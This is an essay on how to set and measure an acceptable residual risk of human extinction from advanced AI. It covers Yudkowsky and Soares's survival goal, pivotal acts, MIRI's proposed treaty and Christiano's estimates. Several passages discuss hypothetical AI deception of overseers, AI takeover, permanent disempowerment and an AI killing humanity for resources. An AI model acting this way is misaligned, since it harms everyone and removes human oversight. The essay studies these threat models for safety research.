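# Acceptable residual extinction risk as a target for AI alignment: how to set it and measure it

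## What it means to accept some risk of extinction

Residual extinction risk is the probability that an advanced AI system will cause the death of every human even after its makers have applied all their safeguards. Many people who work on AI safety do not expect anyone to prove that a very powerful AI will not cause extinction, so they ask how probable survival must be before someone may switch the system on. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, framed their minimal goal in 2022 as a probability of survival rather than a guarantee.

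In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) poses the question on a small scale. He imagines a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then replaces the jump with a manoeuvre whose fatal probability is 10⁻³⁰, and he no longer objects, because crossing a street is far more dangerous than that. The limit of acceptable risk lies somewhere between the two figures. With AI, the possible benefit is much larger than five minutes, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and nobody knows the probability.

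### The basic terms

Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, or at least aims compatible with human survival. Most writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition includes behavior that would not cause human extinction, such as a chatbot flattering its users.

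Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development halted, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones.

Extinction means that no living humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from two other outcomes that people may survive. In an irreversible collapse, humanity permanently loses the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose meaningful influence over their future. "Existential catastrophe" covers all three, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction alone. Writers easily switch between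 the two terms. Häggström, for example, discusses a single acceptable limit first as a limit on existential catastrophe and then as a limit on human extinction.

Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains after all safeguards are applied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and with marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline. Marginal risk can change greatly with the choice of baseline. Suppose a system carries a 10% residual risk of extinction, and a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous one. The marginal risk of releasing the first system may then be close to zero, even though humanity still faces a 10% risk of extinction.

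A risk target is the highest residual risk at which a developer may build or deploy a system. Other writers call it a risk tolerance or a risk threshold.

### Estimate, target and permission

An estimate of extinction risk is a claim about the world and can be wrong. A target is a choice about how much risk to bear. It can be reckless or too cautious, but no measurement will show it to be false. A permission is an act by someone with the authority to let the project go ahead.

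People who disagree about building AI may differ only on how much extinction risk they would accept, or only on how high they think the risk is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at a 2% chance of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström does not state a limit, but he judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages. Someone who held Aaronson's limit and Häggström's estimate would refuse to proceed. A colleague with the same limit and an estimate of 0.5% could agree to proceed, and arguing about values would not settle their disagreement because they differ only in their estimates.

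In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses how likely and how severe the harm is, and only then compares the two and decides about deployment. The criteria come first because an organisation that had already seen the estimate could choose criteria that the system happens to meet.

AI developers mostly don't set an explicit target for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that they rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds describe what a system can do but don't specify how probable the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down for promising to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without naming a maximum, and for giving no acceptance criteria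 for misalignment. Thresholds are also often worded loosely. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (for help with biological weapons) identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

A risk can meet the target and still be unacceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, holds that a residual risk is acceptable only if it does not treat the people who bear it unfairly. That depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. Nobody can obtain redress after an extinction, so on this view the fairness of the risk depends entirely on how the decision to take it is made.

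### Why the target is rarely zero

One reason is that no proof of safety is available for systems of this kind. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to safety and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves, where no general procedure can determine from a system's current safety certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next modification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds related results on neural networks, including that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

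As Großmann says, these are worst-case results. They rule out a checker that works for every system, but leave open whether a particular system can be verified. Gumbau Mezquita allows that someone might verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation could be impractically long. An engineer might also design a system so that a proof is manageable. But a proof of survival would need a formal definition of "leaves humanity alive" and a model of the world to check it in, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate that model is.

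van Lier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They argue that full alignment is impossible because no authority represents everyone, values conflict and change, and engineers cannot encode them in all their complexity. This seems right for alignment in the broad sense, but it carries over poorly to extinction. People who agree on little else would nearly all want an AI to leave them alive. For the narrower aim, the difficulty is whether anyone can reliably instil it and check it.

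Not building superintelligence also has harms and risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and that other technologies threaten humanity too. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, an immediate launch raises the life expectancy of people now alive at any risk of universal death below about 97%. That figure depends on assuming that success would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and on leaving out future generations.

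Not everyone accepts the surgical comparison. The post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* denies that humanity faces a looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert, and concludes that we should tolerate considerably less risk than we would in a collapsing skyscraper. If that is correct, the harm from waiting is mainly a terrible number of individual deaths, while humanity continues. Whether a chance of preventing those deaths can justify a risk of extinction is a question of value that better forecasts will not answer.

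### The case for accepting none

Some people hold that nobody may impose any risk of extinction. *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for this view on the grounds that if a good enough benefit justifies the risk once, a similar benefit will justify it again, and the risks will add up until extinction is nearly certain. People must therefore refuse at some point, and they must do so now because a promise to refuse later can be put off each time it falls due. The essay allows exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction from all causes and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

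The arithmetic behind the worry is sound. If each release carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per release, that chance drops below one half at the 35th release. Häggström gives the same warning about applying Aaronson's 2% separately to each new model from each company. But this assumes the risk stays level. If every release were half as risky as the one before, starting at 2%, the total risk would never reach 4%. A reader who replied to the essay also noted that a successful AGI is supposed to bring lasting safety, after which no more such risks would be taken. So the argument is strong against a fixed allowance per release but much weaker against one limit for the whole sequence, provided that people keep to it.

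Another argument is that eight billion people would bear the risk and almost none of them have consented to it. Medical ethics requires informed consent when a patient is exposed to risk, but Häggström doubts that this rule transfers to AI. If everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and without a universal veto, some people would bear a risk they never accepted. He calls instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. Campaigners for AI "red lines" draw on the stricter ethics of absolute constraints, which forbids certain acts regardless of their consequences.

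Taken literally, a ban on imposing any probability of extinction above zero would forbid crossing the street, since a chance encounter could in principle set off a world war. A defender of the ban can reasonably reply that risks this small do not count as imposing anything on anyone. But that reply turns the ban into a very low target, and someone still has to specify the level.

### Credence in an event that can happen only once

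The probabilities people give for human extinction are credences, which are numbers that express how strongly someone believes something, given the evidence. They can't be long-run frequencies, like the share of heads in many coin tosses, because human extinction can happen only once.

We can measure a forecaster's credence in extinction by asking her to choose between two worlds that are otherwise alike. In one, humanity's survival depends on the AI. In the other, it depends on a single random draw from an urn of 100 balls, and a black ball means extinction. If she prefers the urn when it holds one black ball but prefers the AI when the urn holds twenty, her credence is between 1% and 20%, and further comparisons narrow the range. Bets are the more familiar method, but they fail here because nobody could collect the winnings after extinction. Her credences must also be consistent, so those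 in extinction and survival have to sum to 100%.

A credence depends on what people know, so it can be well above zero for something that was never possible. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, as Häggström recounts, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found it very unlikely but wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and deserved further work. Physicists now know that ignition could not have happened, but those in charge in 1945 had to decide on the evidence they had. Großmann notes that negligence law likewise judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Applied to AI, this approach is called prospective assessment, which means judging a system by the outcomes it can be expected to have, before it is used.

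None of this makes a credence accurate. Careful people can hold very different credences, as experts do today. A forecaster can earn trust through her record on other one-off events. About one in ten of the events she gave a 10% chance should have happened. But her record offers almost no support for a credence of one in a million, because checking it would take millions of forecasts. A credence that low must be based on an understanding of how the system works.

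### Odds and log-odds

Percentages near 0 or 100 can look almost the same even when the odds differ by a large factor. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here to base ten.

| Probability of extinction | Odds of extinction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +3.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
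| One in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |

Log-odds are useful because evidence adds up on this scale. Suppose a safe system is ten times as likely to pass a certain test as a lethal one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a pass divides the odds of extinction by ten and so lowers the log-odds by 1, whatever their starting value. This reduces a credence of 50% to about 9%, but a credence of 99.9% only to about 99%.

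Expected deaths are proportional to the probability of extinction, not to its log-odds. Cutting that probability from 99.9% to 50% is the same change in log-odds as cutting it from 0.1% to one in a million, but it prevents about 500 times as many expected deaths. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, though he doubts that multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can settle the matter by itself. Neither probability nor log-odds measures how much work it takes to reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with a common view in safety engineering about how much it takes.

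Setting a target and judging whether a system meets it involves seven tasks. The first is to choose which event the target covers, either extinction alone or something wider. The second is to choose whether it applies to one system, one year, or everything that anyone builds over a longer period. The third is to set the maximum acceptable risk. Analysts then estimate the risk, and developers and outside evaluators test the system. The results may be gathered into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the risk is too high, engineers try to reduce it, watching for common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The last task is to decide whether to proceed, which also requires settling who may make that decision.

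## The minimal survival goal of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and the goal he set for alignment research is correspondingly modest. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster. In point −2, one of three remarks that precede the list, he explains what he means by calling alignment "lethally difficult". He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a certain kind of very large task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety, for certainty, for an AI that shares exact human values, or for one that handles moral dilemmas well.

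Nate Soares, MIRI's president, adopted the same standard a few months later. His *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) calls an AGI safe if releasing it has at most a 50% chance of causing more than a billion deaths. He and Yudkowsky thought humanity was not on course to meet even this standard, though neither thought it impossible. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. Without the textbook, researchers must find those methods themselves, and nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

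### Four conditions

The goal requires an AI system that can perform a pivotal act, a large task that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The system must also have less than a 50% chance of causing more than a billion deaths. Its builders must have good reason to expect that it will meet both requirements before they switch it on.

The last condition concerns the evidence a team has before it launches an AI. Yudkowsky writes that he no longer cares how a method works or how anyone arrived at it, only about "prospective results". A team could rely on theory, on experiments or on reading the inside of a neural network, provided that its evidence supports the conclusion. A team that launched an AI blindly would not have met the condition even if everyone happened to live. Even if two teams had identical copies of one system, one could meet the goal while the other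 failed because its evidence was weaker.

Much of the rest of *AGI Ruin* explains why such evidence is hard to get. An AI that understands its situation can choose what people see in order to deceive them, and good behaviour in a weak system may not carry over to a powerful one. Yudkowsky asks for "justifiable cause to believe" but does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

### Three invented systems

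Yudkowsky states the goal in several ways within one paragraph, and they are not equivalent. Three hypothetical systems illustrate the differences. Their builders know the probabilities, and each system performs its pivotal act unless it kills everyone.

- System A has a 40% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one.
- System B is certain to kill two billion people and no more.
- System C has a 99% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one.

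| Yudkowsky's wording | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| "Less than roughly certain to kill everybody" | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| A significant chance of any survivors | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| Justified belief that it "will not kill literally everyone" | Doubtful | Passes | Fails |

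System B would kill a quarter of humanity but carries no risk of extinction, and it fails only under the billion-death wording. System A passes under that wording despite a 40% risk of extinction. In a population of eight billion, A also has more expected deaths, 3.2 billion compared with 2 billion for B. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would choose B.

The billion-death wording limits extinction risk indirectly. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, so a system with less than a 50% chance of killing that many must also have less than a 50% chance of causing extinction. But a system can have less than a 50% chance of causing extinction and still fail the billion-death test, as B shows. Oddly, a system certain to kill 900 million people would pass perfectly.

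Whether C meets the goal depends on how "roughly" is read. C probably fails, because Yudkowsky describes the basic challenge as getting a significant chance of survivors, and one in a hundred hardly seems significant. However, he also writes that practically all the difficulty lies in getting to "less than certainty" of killing everyone, and a 99% chance strictly meets that standard. A system with an 80% chance of killing everyone is harder to place, because these looser wordings don't set an exact boundary.

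Only the wording about belief is a problem for System A. Its builders think survival is more likely than not, but a doctor who gave a patient a 60% chance of survival would not tell the family that he will live. If Yudkowsky wants grounds for saying outright that the AI will not kill everyone, he wants much more than a 50% chance of survival. Soares evidently reads him differently, since he quotes Yudkowsky's sentence to support the 50% definition.

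Yudkowsky also writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Taken literally, this makes success depend on the outcome rather than on the chance of survival beforehand. A would then succeed 60% of the time and C 1% of the time, and a reckless team that got lucky would have solved alignment. The remark makes more sense as a way of saying how little he is asking for.

Yudkowsky's loose wording matters little if the possible outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing. He imagines a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. If he is right, more than a billion deaths and extinction are almost the same event, and a system like B would hardly ever arise. Anyone who expects partial catastrophes has to pick one wording. The billion-death version is the best candidate because it is the only one that gives a number for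 both the probability and the harm, and because Soares chose it.

### Why the system has to be useful

If the AI did not have to be useful, success would be trivial. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is extremely safe but does nothing to stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. Soares points out that people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world. He thinks the hard part is building one that also makes a difference to the danger.

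The reason is competition among developers. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Suppose that these rivals have a 90% chance of causing extinction if nobody stops them. Releasing a harmless chatbot leaves the risk at 90%, while launching System A, which stops the rivals whenever it doesn't kill everyone, lowers it to 40%. On these figures, launching the more dangerous system is better for humanity. That conclusion depends on how likely the rivals are to cause extinction and on whether anyone could stop them more safely.

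Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need. He uses an example he does not favour because every real candidate he knows of is something people are unwilling to discuss in public.

He also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", tasks that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would still stop everyone else from building AGI. He argues that stopping everyone else takes a great deal of power in the present world, and that people can't do it by themselves. They would need an AI to find plans they could not have found, and he thinks they would be unable to check such plans fully before acting on them.

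So the system must operate at a level where it could kill everyone, and its design must keep it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. Requiring the AI to be useful makes it harder to keep safe, because the abilities that would let it stop every rival would also let it kill billions. Soares suspects that anyone who reduced the chance of a billion deaths to below 50% would probably have done so by keeping the AI too weak to be of much use.

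The argument is weaker where it concludes that if an AI's help is useful, people cannot check it. An AI might help by doing a great deal of ordinary research very quickly, and people could check that work piece by piece. Yudkowsky would answer that such help does not stop a rival. The disagreement is then about how much must happen before rivals stop being a threat.

### Why Soares rejects both proof and precaution

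Soares remarks that his definition does not involve certainty or proof. He doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about the AI systems that matter, and he does not think pushing for proofs would be fruitful. He adds that people often wrongly believe proof was central to MIRI's strategy. His objection is practical and separate from the mathematical limits on verification. Even if proofs were possible in principle, a researcher who insisted on one might spend scarce years on it and neglect weaker evidence that could have been enough.

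Soares is just as dismissive of the precautionary principle, which he describes as advising people never to take risks even when the benefits clearly dominate. This describes the strictest version of the principle. Milder versions only require those who want to go ahead to show that the danger is acceptable, and his own demand for a useful AI that probably spares humanity comes close to this. He rejects giving safety infinite weight. He says that ordinary engineers don't do this, and that nobody would build a bridge if they did.

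Soares also has a positive reason for accepting some risk. He thinks humanity should eventually build superintelligences, because whether the universe's resources go towards something wonderful depends on the quality and quantity of thought applied to the task. Survival is one part of that aim. But he does not want to rush, and in the same post he supports researchers who do less work on making AI more capable and publish less, to give humanity time to solve alignment. Someone can therefore reject the precautionary principle and still think that present development is far too dangerous.

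### The coin-toss objection

One reader asked Soares whether he would be comfortable releasing an AI that had a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing at least hundreds of millions. Such an AI would be safe by his definition. If the definition is read as permission to launch, it allows a developer to take a roughly even chance of killing billions of people without asking most of them.

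Other readers replied that the figure indicates how far away success is, and both texts support this reading. Yudkowsky thinks that a team able to make extinction less than nearly certain could get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares compares the task to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which an engineer could probably improve without much trouble. If so, a team that reached 50% would have no reason to launch before improving the system further. On this reading, the 50% is a milestone for research, and a risk target for deployment could be much lower.

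The reply depends on the claim that the remaining reduction is easy. Suppose instead that a team has reduced the risk to 45% and needs three more years to reach 5%, while a rival with a far more dangerous system is six months behind. The team must decide whether to launch at 45%. On Yudkowsky's own account of competition, this situation is likely, so if he is wrong about the effort required, the milestone may become the level of risk at which someone launches.

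Another defence of the 50% figure does treat it as permission to launch. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "take" such a system because he believed the alternative was near-certain death from somebody else's AI. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery rests on the same reasoning. This defence can hold even if further reductions in risk are hard, but only if the alternative is as bad as Yudkowsky believed. If governments could stop every developer, launching System A would create a 40% risk of extinction where there might have been almost none.

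### What MIRI says now

In 2022 Yudkowsky did not think people could simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that restraint by the powerful actors would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software halted worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for something close to such a halt.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book proposes a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Soares also argued for an international ban in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

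The book's title sounds more certain than Yudkowsky and Soares intend. In MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would mention that first. They still consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, and the page gives no level of risk at which building superintelligence would become acceptable.

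A forecast that AI will kill everyone should also be kept separate from the book's conditional claim. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure combines how dangerous superintelligence would be with how likely people are to build it, so an effective ban could lower it without any advance in alignment. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discusses his objection to quoting a bare probability of doom and includes a version of that probability that applies only if people build superintelligence soon and under present conditions, which is closer to what a risk target needs. Kraus considers the 99.5% figure premature because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or how the world will change before superintelligence arrives.

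MIRI's clearest recent statement about acceptable risk comes from its Technical Governance Team, which MIRI credits with helping to draft the book's treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their argument is meant to persuade governments that accept the 10% figure many experts give, so it does not require readers to share Yudkowsky's pessimism.

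Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid anyone to train an AI using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for many of the near-frontier models of 2025. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10²², and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make AI more capable without larger training runs. People could still use existing AI. The halt could last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely.

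Scher and colleagues do not give a number for "safely", but they observe that society takes strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill millions of times fewer people. A limit consistent with that comparison would have to be well below 0.1%, though they do not draw this conclusion. All three invented systems, including System A, would fail their standard.

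MIRI's apparent shift from accepting a 50% risk to rejecting a 10% risk arises partly because different authors were answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares were describing how little they would count as success in alignment, while Scher and colleagues ask what governments should allow. The assumed alternative has also changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky compared a dangerous AI with the even more dangerous AI that a rival would soon build. A working treaty would remove the rival, and with it the strongest reason to accept a 40% risk. If the treaty failed, the 2022 comparison would apply again. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

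### Christiano's rival view

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he calls the idea that safety depends on one decisive "pivotal act" misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems could lower the danger through several contributions, none of which has to stop every rival. They could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the risk from unaligned AI, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively.

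The disagreement affects which systems are worth building. An AI that only helped researchers find and fix flaws in alignment methods would fail Yudkowsky's condition of usefulness, but Christiano's view is that it could make a real contribution. He expects such help to arrive before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks research is usually much easier to check than to produce. Christiano is concerned with the combined effect of many systems, most of them weaker than the one powerful system that must meet Yudkowsky's standard at a critical moment.

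Christiano also objects to the politics of a pivotal act. He argues that a laboratory powerful enough to destroy the world's AI chips could also impose a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He admits that ordinary political efforts to restrict AI would need unusual success by historical standards, but he gives that success a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. MIRI's turn towards a treaty brings it closer to him on this point, although he was not calling for a worldwide halt.

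A reader of Soares's post raised a related objection, opposing any plan to build an AI that would ensure nobody ever built a misaligned one. The reader described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring as well as alignment. That process would have to keep working for as long as people built powerful AI. A successful pivotal act would end the danger from rivals, but relying on one would concentrate the risk in a single attempt.

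Christiano advises people who think the situation looks doomed to maximise the log-odds of success, without giving a minimum probability of survival. By that measure, reducing the risk from 99% to 90% is worth as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%, since both divide the odds of disaster by eleven. Under Yudkowsky's billion-death wording, a system whose risk fell from 99% to 90% would still fail. The log-odds rule is better for choosing research projects because it counts progress at any level of risk, but a developer cannot use it to decide when to launch, because it contains no threshold.

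Christiano says he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them, so his essay does not refute the case for a pivotal act, but it shows how much that case assumes about the order in which AI abilities will appear. If AI becomes very useful for alignment research well before it can overpower humanity, there may be time to improve many systems gradually. If the two abilities arrive together, Yudkowsky's demand for one powerful and reliable system is much harder to avoid.

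The two men also describe the disaster differently. Christiano's first concern is that AI will permanently take control from humanity, whether or not it kills everyone. In September 2026, he wrote that he expects this if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An AI that took control forever and killed no one would satisfy the billion-death limit, but Christiano would still count that as a catastrophe.

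## Choosing what counts as survival, over what period and for how many systems

Suppose a government requires AI developers to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1%. Nobody can check whether a developer has complied until the government says which event counts as a catastrophe, over what period, and whether the 1% covers one system or every system that anyone builds. These choices can change the risk figure severalfold even if the AI stays the same.

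### Six candidate events

A target could cover any of the events below. Beside each is an outcome that would narrowly avoid it.

| Event | Outcome that narrowly avoids it |
|---|---|
| No living humans | A single survivor |
| No population able to reproduce | A small but fertile community |
| Most humans dead | 49% of people dead |
| More than a billion dead, Yudkowsky's limit | 900 million dead |
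| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Survivors who could rebuild after centuries |
| Permanent disempowerment | People who hand most decisions to AI but can take them back |

If a disease left everyone alive but sterile, the last person might die a hundred years later. Sienicki and Sienicki treat infertility and extinction as separate events because predicting that one will lead to the other requires further assumptions about biology, the technology that remains and what people do in the meantime, such as whether doctors find a cure. A target that counted only deaths within ten years would miss this disaster.

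Collapse is harder to define. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a large and lasting decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilisation, but they propose no numerical threshold. An assessor would have to choose which capacities matter and how much of each must return. Showing that a collapse is irreversible is even harder. Survivors who have not rebuilt after 200 years might still do so after 400, so the assessor needs a reason why they never could.

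Permanent disempowerment has the same problem with permanence, and it also requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose. It could happen without a disaster if people handed over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer reverse the arrangement. An estimate that starts from a sudden catastrophe will omit this route. For example, if there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that wrecks civilisation, and half of such catastrophes would be permanent, the risk from this route is 1%. A further 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe would bring the total risk to 4%.

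An assessor cannot find the total risk by adding up the risks of the different events, because the events overlap. If the risks of extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment are 1%, 1% and 2%, the chance of at least one of them is between 2% and 4%, depending on how likely they are to occur together.

### One forecaster, several answers

In 2023, Paul Christiano published separate guesses for several of these events, so we can see how much one person's estimate changes with the choice of event. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

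| Event | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because AI takes over | 11% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

If governments accepted these guesses and set a worldwide limit of 25%, the risks of takeover and of mass death would be within it, but the risk of a ruined future, at 46%, would be far above it. That 46% includes 22% for takeover and 9% for mass death without a takeover (through a more destructive war, for example). The other 15%, about a third of the total, is for lasting mistakes that involve neither, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

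None of the four figures is an estimate of literal extinction, although people often quote such figures as if they were. Christiano later said he had loosely treated mass death without a takeover as nearly the same as extinction and was unsure of his exact view. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, so the gap between 20% and 22% means nothing. The gap between 11% and 46% is more meaningful because it comes mostly from counting more outcomes.

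His figures allow for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. His main estimate of the chance that AI systems built by humans take over is 15%, but he would put it at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, so the lower figure is the relevant kind.

### Would a victorious AI leave survivors?

Christiano thinks that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. Soares disagrees, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them even without hostility. It could use the energy in living things and the energy of the Sun, whose light people need. It would also have a reason to remove a species that had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Soares points out that horses became far less numerous after the car arrived, and that the remaining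 ones survive because some people like them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the common argument that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is big enough. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he will not send to a stranger merely because he is rich. People could not rely on buying the sunlight either, because a strong country gains from trading with a weak one but may gain more by taking its land.

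Both arguments assume that the AI does not care about people. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could easily spend the $77, and that what matters is whether he wants to. So the dispute is about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people. Soares believes that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

Christiano replied to him in the comments on the same post, guessing that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mainly because keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, roughly $100 a year for all of humanity, on goals as minor as treating fictional characters well. If sparing humanity takes so little, even a weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the material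 gain from killing everyone. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%.

Christiano did not find the 50% reassuring. AIs at war with each other might be unable to risk even a short delay. A weak AI might have to kill or threaten people to win at all, and a stronger one might have a goal incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources out of pure indifference.

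In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be a 25% chance of literal extinction and about half of humanity would die on average. Greenblatt attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable, about 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

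His figure for industrial expansion depends on two guesses. He thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He allowed a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, racing each other or careless about minor goals. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about 0.7, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He adjusted for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, and arrived at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

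Both guesses are open to challenge. One reader replied that a billionth of everything an AI could eventually reach might still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI gives up a small share of its resources however rich it becomes, as people do when they leave a weaker group alone. Nobody has shown which sort an advanced AI would have. In later comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised to about 35% his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something to them as bad as death.

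He changed his mind partly because he was uncertain about what counts as extinction. An AI might scan people's brains and run the scans on computers as "uploads". Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death if the scan is never run. Soares would not say that an AI had spared us by building an improved imitation of humanity. He also said he was not confidently ruling out a small human future, perhaps in an alien zoo. Two people could therefore predict the same events and disagree about whether humanity had survived, so a target has to settle such cases in advance.

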